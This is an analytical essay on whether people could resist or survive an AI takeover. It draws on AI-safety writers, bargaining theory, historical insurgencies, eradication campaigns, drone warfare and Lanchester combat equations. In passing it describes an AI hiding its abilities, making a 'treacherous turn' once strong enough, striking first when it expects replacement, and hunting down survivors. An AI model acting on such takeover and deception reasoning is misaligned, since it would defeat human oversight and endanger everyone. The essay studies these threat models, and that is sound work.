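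*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a scenario in which most people die, though the machines have no superweapon and no plan to exterminate them. Robots gain legal rights, join unions, and by the early 2030s do nearly all the work and buy most of the goods. Farmland then becomes more profitable for solar panels than for crops, and food runs short. People protest, but they have few votes and little money. Some turn to violence, and the machines quickly kill them as pests. Most of the others starve within a few years.

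Levin thinks passive extinction like this is unlikely, because people would fight before it was too late. For it to happen, an AI would have to care enough about people to take power gently, which is probably harder than taking it by force, but not enough to mind killing billions of them afterward. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, people do fight, but they start late, when they are already poor and outnumbered, because for years the robots were good company and the economy was doing well.

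### If the machines want people alive

People would be most likely to survive under an AI that values them, though they would probably also be least able to fight it. The AI might have picked up some concern for people in training, or it might expect somebody else to reward it for sparing them, such as aliens it could meet later who care about species like ours. Greenblatt takes both possibilities seriously and puts the chance that an AI would care at least a little at 85 percent. A commenter on the notes puts it at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Soares is also doubtful, and thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit about people is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He compares people to horses, whose numbers collapsed after the car arrived and which survive largely because some people like them.

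Survivors are dangerous to an AI mainly because they have already built one superintelligence and could build another. Soares concludes that killing them would be easier than watching them all. A commenter replies that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person using well below a trillionth of its resources. If so, the AI would not need to kill anyone for its own safety, but a resistance would have to organize while several guards, each much smarter than the resistance's leader, watched every member.

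An AI could also keep people in a form that uses fewer resources. Greenblatt's notes estimate that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, while keeping people only as computer copies of their brains might need about a trillionth. An AI with a weak enough motive to preserve people might choose the copies. Greenblatt counts copying people against their will as death, but the AI might disagree. The copies couldn't hide, and the AI could pause them if they resisted.

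Resistance could remove the protection that an AI's slight concern for humanity gives people. Christiano assumes that sparing people would slow the AI by about a month. Rebels who slowed it by a year would make the delay twelve times as long, and the AI might not care enough about people to accept that.

### If the machines fight each other

Rival AIs could help people fight and even win, as some machines do in *Robopocalypse*. But Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Growing a few days faster would hardly matter to the AIs as a group, but an AI that did so could get a larger share of resources than its rivals. Each would then have a reason to take resources that people need, even if all of them would rather keep people alive. Greenblatt adds that the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one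 would benefit from a pandemic.

Soares expects fights between AIs to be short, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. The AIs could also end the fight by making a deal. For this reason, Karnofsky isn't reassured by a balance of power among AIs. If they are willing to work together, what matters to him is their total strength compared with humanity's. People who helped one AI beat another would still have to live under the winner. That might be a great improvement, but they would have won only if the winner gave them back some say over the world.

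### If the machines are weaker than feared

A weaker AI is the only one of the five that could let people win without help. It might misread its enemies, lose control of its robots, or fail to find a small group for years. But it is also more likely to kill people, because it has fewer other ways to protect itself from them. Greenblatt expects more deaths from a takeover by less powerful AIs, and Christiano thinks a weak AI might carry out threats to make people back down. Skynet in *The Terminator* fits this pattern, since it killed billions and still lost.

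Defeat would be evidence that the AI was strong. Suppose equal numbers of strong and weak AIs try to take over, and 80 percent of the strong ones succeed but only 10 percent of the weak ones do. Then 80 out of every 90 successful takeovers, or about 89 percent, come from strong AIs. Survivors could still hope that their enemy was weak, but they would have less reason for hope than before the war.

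A weak AI could also improve. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects AI research to go from adequacy to "parity", where losing the AIs would slow research more than losing the people, in perhaps a couple of years. Another year might take it to "supremacy", where human involvement only slows the research. An AI that kept its data centers could continue this research during the war. The resistance would then face a more capable enemy each year while its own supply of spare parts shrank.

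### When both sides would rather settle

War destroys things that both sides want, so both could usually do better by agreeing on the result in advance. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon set out the modern form of this idea for wars between states. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini apply bargaining theory to a possible war between AIs and humanity.

Let everything the two sides are fighting over be worth 1. The AI wins a war with probability *p*, and the war costs the AI *a* and humanity *h*. Fighting is then worth *p* − *a* to the AI and 1 − *p* − *h* to humanity. Both sides prefer a settlement that gives the AI a share *x* whenever

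*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *h*.

If the AI has an 80 percent chance of winning, and losses from the war would equal 5 percent of the total for the AI and 15 percent for humanity, any deal that gives the AI between 75 and 95 percent is better for both than fighting, even if people might hate it.

There is always a range like this as long as war does damage, so the theory has to explain why wars happen. One cause is that the sides disagree about who would win. If people in this example think the AI has only a 30 percent chance, they will give up at most 45 percent, while the AI won't accept less than 75. People are very likely to make this mistake if the AI has been hiding its abilities. The AI could correct them by showing what it can do, but that might also show them how to stop it.

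Another cause is that neither side can trust the other to keep a deal. Suppose the AI has a 50 percent chance of winning this year and will have a 99 percent chance next year. It can offer people half the world now, but nothing prevents it from demanding the rest next year. For people, fighting now is worth 0.5 − 0.15, or 35 percent of the total, much more than they could expect to keep later. An AI that expects its developers to replace it has a similar reason to strike first. Greenblatt thinks impatient AIs would be more willing to accept deals from people, since a distant victory is worth less to them.

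After a takeover, survivors would have very little to bargain with, but they might not need much. The most that the AI would give up to avoid a final campaign against them is (1 − *p*) + *a*, where 1 − *p* is its chance of losing and *a* is the loss it would suffer from fighting. Leaving people alone might take only a billionth of its resources, and even a one-in-a-million chance of losing is a thousand times larger than that. The AI could therefore have reason to make peace with a resistance that had no realistic hope of victory, provided that the peace removed the danger.

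Making such a peace last would be very hard. The survivors would have to promise never to build another superintelligence, and they couldn't bind their grandchildren to that promise. In return, the AI would have to promise to leave them alone, even after better weapons let it kill them with almost no effort.

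## Records of conquest, insurgency and eradication

Spain and the last independent Inca state made a similar peace in 1566, and it lasted six years. The Spaniards had beaten the Inca Empire quickly. Francisco Pizarro captured the emperor, Atahualpa, in November 1532 and took the capital, Cusco, a year later. He then put a young prince, Manco Inca, on the throne as a puppet. In 1536 Manco raised a huge army and besieged the Spaniards in Cusco for most of a year. When the siege failed, he withdrew to Vilcabamba, a region of steep forested mountains to the northwest, where he and his sons ruled a small state from 1537 to 1572.

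Spanish horses were nearly useless on the mountain paths, and Manco's people learned to use captured weapons. But the Spaniards could still reach Vilcabamba, and an expedition sacked it in 1539. Manco barely escaped. The Spaniards didn't complete the conquest largely because they were fighting one another in civil wars that lasted until the 1550s. Manco took in some refugees from the losing side of one of these wars, and they stabbed him to death in the hope of earning a pardon.

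Afterward, Spain negotiated because it was cheaper than fighting. One of Manco's sons left Vilcabamba in 1557 in return for estates, and another signed a treaty in 1566. In 1572, after the Incas killed a Spanish envoy, a new viceroy who wanted to eliminate the Inca state declared war. About 250 Spaniards and a couple of thousand native allies took Vilcabamba within months. They caught its last ruler, Túpac Amaru, as he fled toward the Amazon, and beheaded him in Cusco.

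The Inca resistance lasted 35 years, then fell in the first summer it faced a united and determined enemy. People in Vilcabamba in 1560 could easily have mistaken their survival for a sign of strength, as Morpheus did.

### An empire and 168 soldiers

Pizarro began that conquest with 168 soldiers. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* uses such cases to argue against the view that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues that small groups have used a modest lead in technology and a better grasp of strategy to conquer large societies. His third example, Afonso de Albuquerque, was a Portuguese commander who seized key trading ports around the Indian Ocean in the same period.

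The best example is probably Hernán Cortés in Mexico. By the final assault on the Aztec capital in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, many from cities that already wanted to rebel. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too, which Kokotajlo compares to a "treacherous turn", where an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to stop.

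Readers objected that smallpox explained much of the Spanish victory over the Aztecs, since it had killed huge numbers of people and wrecked the Aztec chain of command. Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Europeans this way in Asia, where Afonso succeeded anyway, so it was probably a contributing factor rather than the main one. A critic answered that Afonso mostly took ports, not civilizations, and that successful military campaigns are common in history. In a short later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said he had since read more history and hadn't changed his overall opinion.

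A bigger problem is that all three of Kokotajlo's conquerors succeeded. Others failed, such as Pánfilo de Narváez, who marched into Florida with about 300 men in 1528, of whom four survived. The three successes are enough to answer people who think a small force can't take over a large society, but they don't show how often such attempts succeed.

The essay's more useful implication is that if an AI took over with human help, a resistance would also have to fight other people, some of whom would have good reasons for choosing the other side. The Tlaxcalans, Cortés's main allies, had good reason to join a newcomer with cannons against a cruel neighbor.

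### The Forest Brothers

The Soviet Union annexed Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia in 1940 without a battle, lost them to Germany a year later and began taking them back in 1944. Tens of thousands of men then went into the forests to fight or to avoid conscription and arrest. Lithuania had the largest movement, with about 30,000 partisans at its height in 1945, more than 1% of its population.

At first they fought Soviet troops in fairly large units and lost heavily. They then split into small groups living in camouflaged bunkers, many of them on farms, and the farmers fed the fighters. They also had hope, because they expected the West to go to war with the Soviet Union and free them. Britain sent some agents across the Baltic by fast boat, but Soviet intelligence had penetrated the networks that were supposed to receive them.

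The Soviet security services recruited informers in the villages and sent out squads disguised as partisans to see who would help them. In March 1949 they deported more than 90,000 people from the three Baltic countries to Siberia and other remote places, and the authorities forced most of the remaining farmers into collective farms. This ruined the partisans, who depended on private farmers with food to spare. About 20,000 Lithuanian partisans died in the war, and organized resistance was over by 1953.

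The Baltic states regained their independence in 1990 and 1991, mainly because the Soviet Union was collapsing from within. This is weak evidence for fighting on and waiting, because almost all the partisans were dead by then and their countries had survived without them, with schools, languages and millions of people. Survivors of an AI takeover might not have a society that could wait forty years for the other side to collapse.

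### Eighty-nine insurgencies

Two cases can't show what usually happens, but *How Insurgencies End*, a 2010 study by Connable and Libicki for the American research organization RAND, compared 89 insurgencies. They started from a list of 127 that James Fearon, the bargaining theorist, had compiled with David Laitin, then dropped some and added newer ones. Analysts who knew the regions judged how each war had ended and answered two rounds of questions about it. Governments had won 28, insurgents had won 26, 19 had mixed results, and 16 were still going on.

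That makes insurgents look surprisingly successful, but the sample leaves out most of the failures because it includes only uprisings that reached a certain number of deaths. The study says that most insurgencies fail, and cites an estimate that the Latin American movements modeled on Castro's failed so completely that not even their names survived.

The median insurgency lasted ten years. Skynet's war lasted 32 years, and only four of the 73 finished insurgencies went on that long. Insurgents won two of those four. In general, lasting longer didn't help insurgents, and the government's chances may even have risen slightly with time. There is little support in this record for the belief, held by many rebels, that they win by not losing.

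Sanctuary and outside help made much more difference. The table shows how the finished insurgencies ended, using RAND's counts.

| Insurgents' situation | Insurgents won | Mixed result | Government won |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sanctuary from a willing host** | 20 | 10 | 12 |
| **Sanctuary the host couldn't prevent** | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| **No sanctuary** | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| **Support from a state, kept up** | 19 | 5 | 3 |
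| **Support from a state, later withdrawn** | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| **Support only from groups other than states** | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| **No outside support** | 1 | 4 | 12 |

Rebels with reliable support from a state won 19 wars and lost three. Those with no outside support won one out of 17, or about 6 percent. (The study's text instead gives three out of 18, or about 17 percent, without explaining the difference.) In Greece, Communist rebels relied on Yugoslavia for supplies and a safe place to regroup until it closed its border to them in July 1949. They had lost the war by the end of the year, although they had also made the mistake of fighting a much larger army in the open.

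These are correlations, as Connable and Libicki stress, and states may prefer to back rebels who are already winning. Still, a human resistance after a global takeover would start with the conditions in the worst rows of the table. It would have no outside state like Yugoslavia to help it, and the nearest substitute would be a rival AI or land that the machines had no use for. RAND found that a base inside the country may be as valuable as one abroad, but people would have to hold it without outside supplies.

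Popular support mattered too, though less clearly. Many separatists were popular in their own region and lost anyway because the region was small. Among the other insurgencies with a clear winner, popular rebels won ten and lost two, while unpopular ones won four and lost eleven. A resistance to machines might well be popular, at least if people weren't living as comfortably as they do in the middle of *AI 2027*.

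Skynet's plan to kill John Connor was reasonable, judging by the record of attacks on insurgent leaders. In 43 of the cases, the insurgents had one dominant military leader. Governments that killed or captured him won eight times and lost three, while those that didn't won six times and lost fifteen. But attacks on leaders usually caused civilian deaths or some other backlash, and sending a robot to shoot every Sarah Connor in the phone book is likely to lose popular support.

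### What winning governments did

RAND's *Paths to Victory*, a 2013 study led by Christopher Paul, looks at the same kind of war from the government's side. It covers 71 insurgencies that ended by 2010 and uses data on nearly 300 factors for each to test 24 ideas about how to defeat insurgents. In a short article on the results, also titled *Paths to victory*, Paul reports that 17 of the ideas had strong support.

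The Strategist's *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context* reports that three conditions held in every government victory and never occurred together when insurgents won: the government's forces adapted, the government and its forces were clearly committed, and they reduced the insurgents' supply of money, recruits and equipment. *Victory has a thousand fathers*, an earlier version of the research with 30 cases, found that cutting off such supplies was the best single predictor of a government's success, although popular support also mattered.

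A capable AI would probably meet all three conditions. It could change tactics overnight on every front, its soldiers wouldn't desert, and it could cut off a resistance's supplies by running the world's factories and withholding what they produce. Real governments often failed on commitment, as soldiers sold their rifles and officers stayed home or changed sides. Connable and Libicki consider desertion and defection among the best signs that a government is about to fall. Rebels can't expect many defections from an army of identical copies unless the copies come to disagree with one another.

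Paul, Clarke and Grill (2012), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis of 30 Insurgencies, 1978-2008*, found that repression wins phases of a war but usually not the whole war. The usual explanation is that a government needs the population's cooperation and loses it by being brutal. This is reassuring only to the extent that an AI needs something from people. Mass deportation worked in the Baltic countries, where the Soviet Union cared more about holding the territory than about keeping any particular Balts there.

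### Enemies who could go home

Insurgents did best when they fought for independence or majority rule, winning eight times and losing once, in Kenya. This record is less encouraging for people living under foreign machines than it looks, because it came from a period when European empires were giving up their colonies and white minority governments were losing support everywhere. Even Kenya, where the rebels lost, was independent within a few years. Paul and his team removed such wars from the main analysis in *Paths to Victory* because they thought the tide of history had decided them, rather than anything the armies did. They also dropped one case with an unclear outcome, which left 59.

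The foreign powers fighting in Algeria and Vietnam could go home, so the rebels had to make them want to leave, which is much easier than destroying them. France had largely beaten the Algerian rebels in the field by the end of the 1950s, but Algeria still became independent in 1962 because the French were tired of the war. The United States had more than half a million troops in Vietnam in 1968 and could have fought on for decades if voters at home had been willing.

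An AI that ruled the Earth would have no homeland to withdraw to, and no voters or grieving parents to worry about. It might not tire of the expense either, since that would be a small part of a growing economy. Past rulers also wanted things that only living subjects could give them, so the weaker side had something to withhold. Spain wanted Indian labor in its silver mines and tribute from Indian villages, and it cared enough about looking legitimate to spend years coaxing Inca princes out of the mountains.

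Most of the rebels' usual weaknesses should carry over to a war against machines because, unlike most of their historical advantages, they don't depend on the enemy being human. Fighters would still have to eat, and somebody would have to grow the food. They would still need to trust strangers in order to recruit, and some recruits would still be informers. If there was more than one AI, however, quarrels among them could keep a resistance alive, as quarrels among the conquerors did at Vilcabamba.

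Based on RAND's two counts, a starting estimate for the chance that a resistance without outside help succeeds is about 6 to 17 percent. The chance after a global AI takeover is probably well below that, because those rebels could still buy weapons made elsewhere and speak to a world outside the war, and many faced governments that could barely pay their own police.

### The last goats on Santiago

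The closest records of an enemy that wants no survivors and has no use for them come from wildlife management. Sailors and settlers brought goats to the Galápagos Islands, where the goats stripped much of the vegetation that giant tortoises and other native animals depend on. Between 1997 and 2006, Ecuador's national park service and the Charles Darwin Foundation ran Project Isabela to eradicate the goats on the largest affected islands. *Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands* (Carrion, Donlan and colleagues, 2011) reports that the project removed over 140,000 goats from more than 500,000 hectares for $10.5 million.

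On Santiago Island, hunters started on foot with dogs and later shot goats from helicopters. They killed more than 79,000 goats over four and a half years, most at a cost of $10 to $100 each. The last 1,000, little more than 1 percent of the total, took a year and a half and cost $2 million, about a third of the whole budget. The final few cost over $10,000 each.

Those last goats had learned to hide, so the hunters used other goats to find them. They caught some goats, fitted them with radio collars and let them go. Goats like company, so these "Judas goats" went looking for the survivors while a helicopter followed. The most effective, known as Mata Haris, were sterilized females that vets had put into permanent heat. According to National Geographic's *Galápagos Monday*, Judas goats led hunters to the last 1,174 goats on Santiago between June 2004 and November 2005. A year later, people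 and dogs searched the whole island again and found only Judas goats.

The Soviet squads dressed as partisans worked in much the same way. In both cases the hunters could let those in hiding find one another, because social animals seek company even when staying alone would be safer. People are at least as social as goats, and they may also carry phones that can be tracked.

The last survivors cost more to hunt, but the overall cost of eradication fell quickly with practice. On Isabela, a much larger island, the hunters mostly used helicopters from the start and spent about $9 per hectare, compared with $110 on Santiago. The Earth has about 15 billion hectares of land, so searching all of it would cost roughly $130 billion at the Isabela rate and $1.6 trillion at the Santiago rate. Governments spend about $2.7 trillion a year on their armed forces. People would be far harder to hunt than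 goats, since they can dig, plan and shoot down helicopters, but an AI that owned the world economy could pay even ten times as much.

An AI's goals would determine whether it hunted down the last survivors. The park service kept going past 99 percent because a few remaining goats would have repopulated the island. An AI that worried about survivors building a rival would have a similar reason to finish. One that only wanted people out of the way of its solar panels could skip the last stage, which takes the most effort.

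### How eradications fail

The goats of Pinta, a smaller island, came back twice from apparent extinction. Fishermen released one male and two females there in 1959, and within about fifteen years there were tens of thousands. Hunters killed most of them in the 1970s, then visited less and less often. The authorities wrongly declared Pinta free of goats in 1985 and again in 1990, when they had killed the goats they could find but set up no program to check for others. A better-organized campaign later removed the last goats, and Galápagos Conservancy's *Project Isabela* dates the official declaration to 2003.

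Rats did even better on Henderson Island, an uninhabited coral island in the South Pacific. In 2011, conservationists dropped poisoned bait on it from helicopters. The island probably had between 50,000 and 100,000 rats, and later genetic work suggested that only 60 to 80 survived. More than 99.8 percent had died, but within a few years there were as many rats as before.

Human survivors couldn't recover that quickly. Even at a very fast 4 percent a year, 70 people would need nearly 180 years to become 75,000, which would give the hunters plenty of time to notice. Pinta is a more useful precedent. Its goats survived mainly because people were careless and stopped looking too early. A resistance might get the same chance if the machines decided that it was finished, provided that it didn't then reveal itself with an attack, such as blowing up a substation.

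People also helped the goats, much as a foreign sponsor helps an insurgency. Carrion and colleagues count at least twelve occasions since 1990 when people deliberately put goats on islands in the Galápagos. Some wanted a supply of meat. Others were fishermen in a dispute with the park over permits, who had realized that a few live goats could undo millions of dollars of work. During a protest in 2004, they threatened to release goats on Fernandina, the one large island that had never had any. In 2011 goats remained on three islands, all with human residents. On Isabela, planners had put off clearing the southern end partly because it had a town. The dispute between the fishermen and the park gave the goats a better chance of surviving than anything they did themselves.

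### Newly dominant species

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried to estimate probabilities from records like these. He collected reference classes, which are groups of past events similar enough to a new one to suggest how likely it is. One class covers the arrival of a new and more capable species. For extinction, it includes the share of island bird species lost to invasive mammals and figures for humanity's effects on other species. For takeover, it includes the share of the world's land that people use and the share of animal biomass made up of people and their livestock.

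The estimates vary widely with the comparison used. For extinction, they range from zero to 67 percent, with a weighted average of 6.7 percent and a geometric mean, which is less affected by a few large values, of 0.5 percent. For takeover, they range from less than one in ten billion to 50 percent, with an ordinary average of 6 percent and a geometric mean of 0.014 percent. The tiny figures presumably come from comparisons that account for how exceptional humans are, since almost no new species becomes dominant.

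The method can give either 6 percent or 0.014 percent from the same list, so it hasn't settled much. Freitas-Groff recognizes that nothing in the past closely resembles superhuman AI, and his own final probabilities are higher than the ones in the report. He writes in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* that the exercise made him think AI more important but human extinction itself less likely. The animal record supports that distinction. People have taken over most of the planet while exterminating only a small fraction of its species, usually unintentionally, and few of the surviving species could be said to be resisting.

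*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a more optimistic reading of the same history. It argues that species and human groups with conflicting goals have often ended up in arrangements that weren't catastrophic for either, so a misaligned AI would probably cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, by contrast, uses historical analogies to argue that an agent with a decisive strategic edge could make ordinary checks on power practically useless. There are plenty of historical examples for both views. The optimistic one is also less useful to a resistance than it sounds, because animals that do well in cities, such as crows and foxes, do so by staying out of people's way rather than fighting them.

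### Hiding from drones

Manco Inca could hide in a forest, and so could a Lithuanian farmer in 1945, but fighters today have to hide from cheap aircraft with thermal cameras. Armies have learned the most about this in Ukraine. In a February 2025 report for the Royal United Services Institute, a defense think tank in London, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Near the front, any vehicle that moved in daylight was likely to attract a drone.

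They also estimated that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into the target by video link, never reached it. Jamming and bad weather stopped many of them. Infantry adapted by moving in twos and threes, waiting for fog, wearing cloaks that hide body heat and spending weeks at a time in cellars. So people can still hide within a few kilometers of an enemy who is looking for them, but they do very little while hiding, and somebody has to bring them food and batteries, often by drone.

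Jamming also gives less protection than it used to. Some drones now trail a thin optical fiber in place of a radio link, and others can steer themselves through the last part of an attack. An AI with enough computing power could replace human pilots, who have been one of the main limits on how many drones an army can use well.

Drones can also be used to hunt individuals. A United Nations commission of inquiry reported in May 2025 that Russian drone operators had deliberately attacked civilians along more than 100 kilometers of the Dnipro River, around the city of Kherson, and had killed nearly 150. They targeted people walking, cycling or waiting for a bus. Many residents left, and those who stayed went out as little as possible. This is close to what Reese describes in *The Terminator*, except that people controlled the drones.

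The best recent evidence that people can stay hidden comes from Gaza. Israel controlled the air over its roughly 365 square kilometers, watched it constantly, intercepted phone communications and used AI to help choose targets. Hamas still hid hostages there for two years, largely in tunnels, and released the last 20 living hostages under a ceasefire in October 2025. Israeli troops had rescued only eight alive. But the captors could draw on supplies meant for about two million civilians, and Israel held back in some places for fear of killing the hostages. A machine army without that constraint could collapse the tunnels.

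The machines would also have a great deal of land to search. The most heavily watched part of Ukraine is a band roughly 1,000 kilometers long and 30 wide, or about one five-thousandth of the Earth's land surface. A few people in a Siberian forest would be much safer today than two soldiers in a Ukrainian tree line. If the number of drones doubled every year, however, they could watch all of the world's land as closely in only 12 or 13 years. Satellites already photograph nearly all of it every day, and although their images can't show a person under a tree, they can show a new potato field.

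People could still stay hidden for a long time, but only in small groups that don't farm in the open, use radios or attack anything. August Sabbe, one of the last Forest Brothers in Estonia, avoided the Soviet authorities for more than thirty years. Two KGB agents posing as fishermen found him by a river in 1978, when he was 69, and he drowned as they tried to arrest him.

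## Calculations of combat and survival

August Sabbe lasted so long partly because he was alone. A patrol that fires blindly into a forest is more likely to hit somebody if a hundred people are hiding there than if one is, so a guerrilla force should get harder to destroy as it shrinks. Military analysts turned this idea into equations in the early 1960s. The results are more encouraging for an outnumbered resistance than most of the historical record, at least if the enemy has no factories.

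### A battle in the open

The equations adapt a model that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916, with air combat in mind. Imagine a battle in which everyone can see and shoot at everyone on the other side. How fast each side loses units then depends only on how many enemies are shooting at it. Say there are *R* machines and *G* human fighters, each fighter destroys *a* machines a day, and each machine kills *c* fighters a day. Then

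machines lost per day = *aG*

fighters lost per day = *cR*.

Both rates keep changing as the two sides shrink, but MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, shows how to find the winner without following the battle day by day. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the number of machines lost for each fighter who dies, *aG*/*cR*. Adding up the losses over the whole battle, which takes a little calculus, then shows that the quantity

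*aG*² − *cR*²

stays the same from start to finish. If it starts above zero, the fighters can't be the side that runs out, because with no fighters left it would be below zero. So the fighters win if *aG*² is greater than *cR*² at the start.

Because force size is squared, numbers count for more than quality. In MacKay's example, a force whose units are each three times as effective still loses to one twice its size, because two squared is four, which is more than three.

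In an invented battle, 1,000 machines face 100 fighters. Each fighter destroys a machine every ten days (*a* = 0.1), and each machine kills a fighter every hundred days (*c* = 0.01), so one person is as deadly as ten machines. But *aG*² is 1,000 and *cR*² is 10,000, so the machines win. All the fighters die in a little over ten days, and about 949 machines are left.

The fighters would do much better if they could attack the machines one small group at a time. MacKay shows that a force that fights in *N* equal parts, one after another, has only 1/*N* of its normal strength. If the fighters caught the machines in 20 separate groups of 50, they would destroy all of them and have about 71 people left. Guerrillas have always tried to do this, but it works only when the groups can't help one another, and an AI that controlled every machine would detect an ambush within seconds.

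### Fighters who hide

Deitchman (1962), in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare*, changed the rule for one of the two sides. Guerrillas in an ambush can see the regular troops, so the troops' losses are the same as before. But the troops can only fire into the area where they think the guerrillas are. How many they hit depends on how much they fire and also on how many guerrillas are there to hit. With machines in place of the troops,

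machines lost per day = *aG*

fighters lost per day = *bRG*.

Here *b* is a small number that depends on how lethal the fire is and how widely the fighters have spread out. Dividing one rate by the other again gives the machines lost per fighter killed. This time *G* cancels out and leaves *a*/*bR*, and adding up the losses shows that the quantity

*aG* − (*b*/2)*R*²

never changes. The fighters therefore win if, at the start,

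*aG* > (*b*/2)*R*².

Suppose the 100 fighters in the example hide, and *b* is 0.00001. The machines kill one of them on the first day instead of ten. At the start *aG* is 10 and (*b*/2)*R*² is 5, so the fighters win. The difference between the two terms stays at 5 throughout the war, so 50 fighters are still alive when the last machine is gone. The war takes about 157 days.

Deitchman similarly found that guerrillas could beat a larger and better-armed force by choosing tactics that made up for their weaknesses. Governments that had won recent wars against guerrillas had needed far more troops than their opponents, and he thought that ratio would be extremely difficult to reduce.

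Spreading out helps too. With these numbers, 100 hidden fighters can beat up to about 1,400 machines. If they occupy twice as much land, the same amount of blind fire hits half as many of them, and they can beat up to 2,000.

A little surveillance is enough to reverse the result. Suppose the machines can see a target 5 percent of the time and fire blindly otherwise. They kill about 1.45 fighters on the first day instead of one, and they eventually win with about 270 machines left. Blind fire becomes less effective as the fighters dwindle, but aimed fire doesn't, so surveillance matters most near the end, when the Judas goats on Santiago were also most useful. Fighters today would have to avoid thermal cameras and satellites nearly all the time to have the advantage described by Deitchman's equation.

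Factories are an even bigger problem. The 100 fighters never destroy more than 10 machines a day. If factories add 20 a day, the machine army grows from the first day, and the fighters can't win even if they hide perfectly well by the model's standards. Hiding only delays their defeat from ten days to about six months. They would need more than 200 people to start reducing the number of machines.

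Attacking the factories makes more sense. A raid that cut production from 20 machines a day to 5 would lower that minimum from 200 fighters to 50. But the cut would have to last, and an AI would presumably guard its factories better than its patrols.

A force that copies itself, like the swarm in *Horizon Zero Dawn*, has no separate factory to raid. If 1,000 machines built 1 percent more each day, they would make 10 on the first day, exactly replacing the 10 they lost. The next day, fewer human fighters would be left to destroy machines, and from then on the swarm would grow.

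### Morale, loyalty and recruits

Real battles fit these equations rather badly. MacKay mentions attempts to match them to Iwo Jima, the Ardennes and Kursk, and notes that the best-fitting version varies enormously from battle to battle, so the model is little use for predicting any particular one. Competent armies also don't fight by the "constant tactically-blind slaughter" it assumes. Military teachers still value the model because it makes people think about the conditions of a fight, and the example of 100 fighters here is useful for the same reason.

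The basic equations leave out morale. The hidden fighters win after losing half their number over five months, with the survivors still attacking at full strength. Many real bands would have broken up long before that. Schaffer (1968), at RAND, added discipline and supporting weapons to the equations for small guerrilla engagements. He still concluded that they couldn't predict the outcome of an insurgency, though they might help check whether casualty claims were believable. Adding morale to the equations for a war against machines would probably only hurt the human side, because robots don't get discouraged.

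Nobody joins or helps the fighters in the example either. *Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts* (Atkinson, Gutfraind and Kress, 2011) models wars in which both sides depend on civilians for recruits, information and supplies. In the basic version, where loyalties are fixed, the outcome depends on what share of the population supports each side, and on how much better each side fights than its enemy in the places where that side is welcome. The initial sizes of the two forces do not affect the outcome.

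If *S* is the share of people who support the government, and *r* is how many times more effective the government is than the rebels in its own areas, the rebels win when

*r* < (1 − *S*)/*S*.

To survive, a government with 10 percent support therefore has to be at least nine times as effective as the rebels on its own ground. In June 2011, Atkinson and his co-writers thought Syria's government would find this hard if the unrest became an armed revolt. It did, and the government lasted until December 2024 with extensive Russian and Iranian help. For Libya, the model pointed to a long stalemate unless foreign forces helped the rebels advance into the regime's own territory. The rebels entered Tripoli in August 2011.

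This formula assumes that both sides need the population, so it gives a silly answer for a takeover by a self-sufficient AI, which would not need people. By the formula, if 1 percent of people supported the machines, the machines would have to be 99 times as effective in friendly areas, and if almost nobody supported them, people would be nearly certain to win.

The same model is more useful for understanding outside help. When a foreign power fights for one side from somewhere the enemy can't hit, such as the air, that side can no longer lose, though it may not win. After a takeover, only a rival AI could provide this kind of help.

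Killing civilians can also bring the guerrillas recruits. An army that can't tell guerrillas from bystanders will hit bystanders, and some of their relatives may join the guerrillas. Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki (2025), in *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare*, study different forms this reaction might take. In one, a little harm brings few recruits, but as the harm increases, the number rises sharply and then levels off. In another, recruitment rises to a peak and then falls, because the violence has frightened people away from the guerrillas or destroyed the villages that supported them. They cite Guatemala and El Salvador as cases where brutality cut insurgents off from their support in this way.

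In such a model, using more firepower can make the stronger side lose. But that happens while recruitment is still rising, and governments often stop escalating around that point because of opinion at home or abroad. Machines that didn't need civilians would have no particular reason to stop before the population was gone.

A resistance would also find it hard to replace its losses with its own children. The hidden fighters in the example at first lose one person a day. A settlement of 500 people growing by 4 percent a year would gain only 20 people in a year, and none of them would be old enough to fight for about fifteen years, so new fighters would have to come from outside.

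### How many people are enough

Humanity could lose every battle and still survive. An attack that killed 99.99 percent of 8.2 billion people would leave 820,000 alive. To reduce the population below 5,000, the extinction threshold in some forecasting studies, it would have to kill all but one person in about 1.6 million.

Conservation biologists call the smallest population likely to last the "minimum viable population". In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed a now well-known rule that a population needs 50 breeding adults to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep enough genetic variety in the long term. The whole population has to be several times larger, since some members are too young or old to breed, and some have many more offspring than others. In 2007 Lochran Traill, Corey Bradshaw and Barry Brook reviewed published estimates of minimum viable population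 for 212 species and found a median of 4,169.

Some estimates of how many people a population needs to survive come from studies of voyages to other stars. In 2018 Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi calculated that a crew of 98 could be enough for a journey lasting thousands of years, if they followed strict rules about who had children with whom. In 2014 the anthropologist Cameron Smith had recommended about 40,000, to allow for disasters on the way. Zion's founding group of 23 people in *The Matrix Reloaded* is smaller than both.

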